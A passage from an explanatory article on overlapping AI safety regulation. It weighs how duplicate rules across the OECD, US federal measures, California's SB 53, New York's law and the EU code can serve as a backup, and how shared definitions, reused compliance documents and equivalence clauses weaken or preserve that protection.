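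The voluntary documents are easier to avoid. A small business can ignore the OECD's questionnaire, though a customer might later want to see its answers. The OECD has also tried to make the questionnaire easier for such businesses. Yasushi Masaki, its deputy secretary-general, told IT-Online that the streamlined process would help small and medium enterprises in particular. The role labels let a business that only uses AI skip some of the questions.

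Some smaller developers have nearly the opposite complaint, that the government has left them out. Nolan found that companies working with open models did not know whether they could submit them for the US government's review. Simplifying the form would not resolve that uncertainty.

### Overlap as a safeguard

Duplicate rules can be useful if one set disappears. The voluntary pledges and the government's voluntary testing of models both survived when President Trump revoked Biden's order. If officials had merged them into the order to save paperwork, revoking it would have ended them too.

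Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar argument, though it doesn't defend overlap itself. The group opposed using SB 53 as the model for a single national standard, partly because New York's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to turn the best industry practices into minimum standards. The group thought a single rulebook would be a bad outcome if Congress chose the weakest one available.

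Overlap protects the public only where the rules are independent of one another, and the state laws have become less independent. California and New York now define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way, so an incident outside one law will usually fall outside the other. New York's law would be a good backup if California repealed SB 53, but it does little to fill the gaps in SB 53. One act of Congress could also override both laws and the Illinois law. The EU code would survive, but American officials would not receive the reports that companies send to Brussels.

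Reusing documents weakens the protection further. If a company gives the same framework to several authorities and the framework omits a danger, all of them may miss it. Independent evaluators and auditors can help because they look beyond what the company has written. Two separate tests of the same model may therefore be worth paying for, and they add much more than two forms describing the same test.

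Equivalence clauses can save companies duplicate work while keeping state enforcement as a backup. In California and New York, a company that chooses to follow the federal rules and then breaks them also violates state law, so the state can act even if federal officials do nothing. If the federal rules disappear or become too weak, the state office must withdraw its approval of them, and the company must report under the state's own rules again. OpenAI's federal proposal would remove more paperwork, but the states could not step in if a federal agency failed to enforce the law.

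New York's legislators reduced duplication by amending their law to copy from California's. Companies now have fewer differences between the two states to track, but the amendments also removed New York's ban on releasing dangerous models, which California never had.
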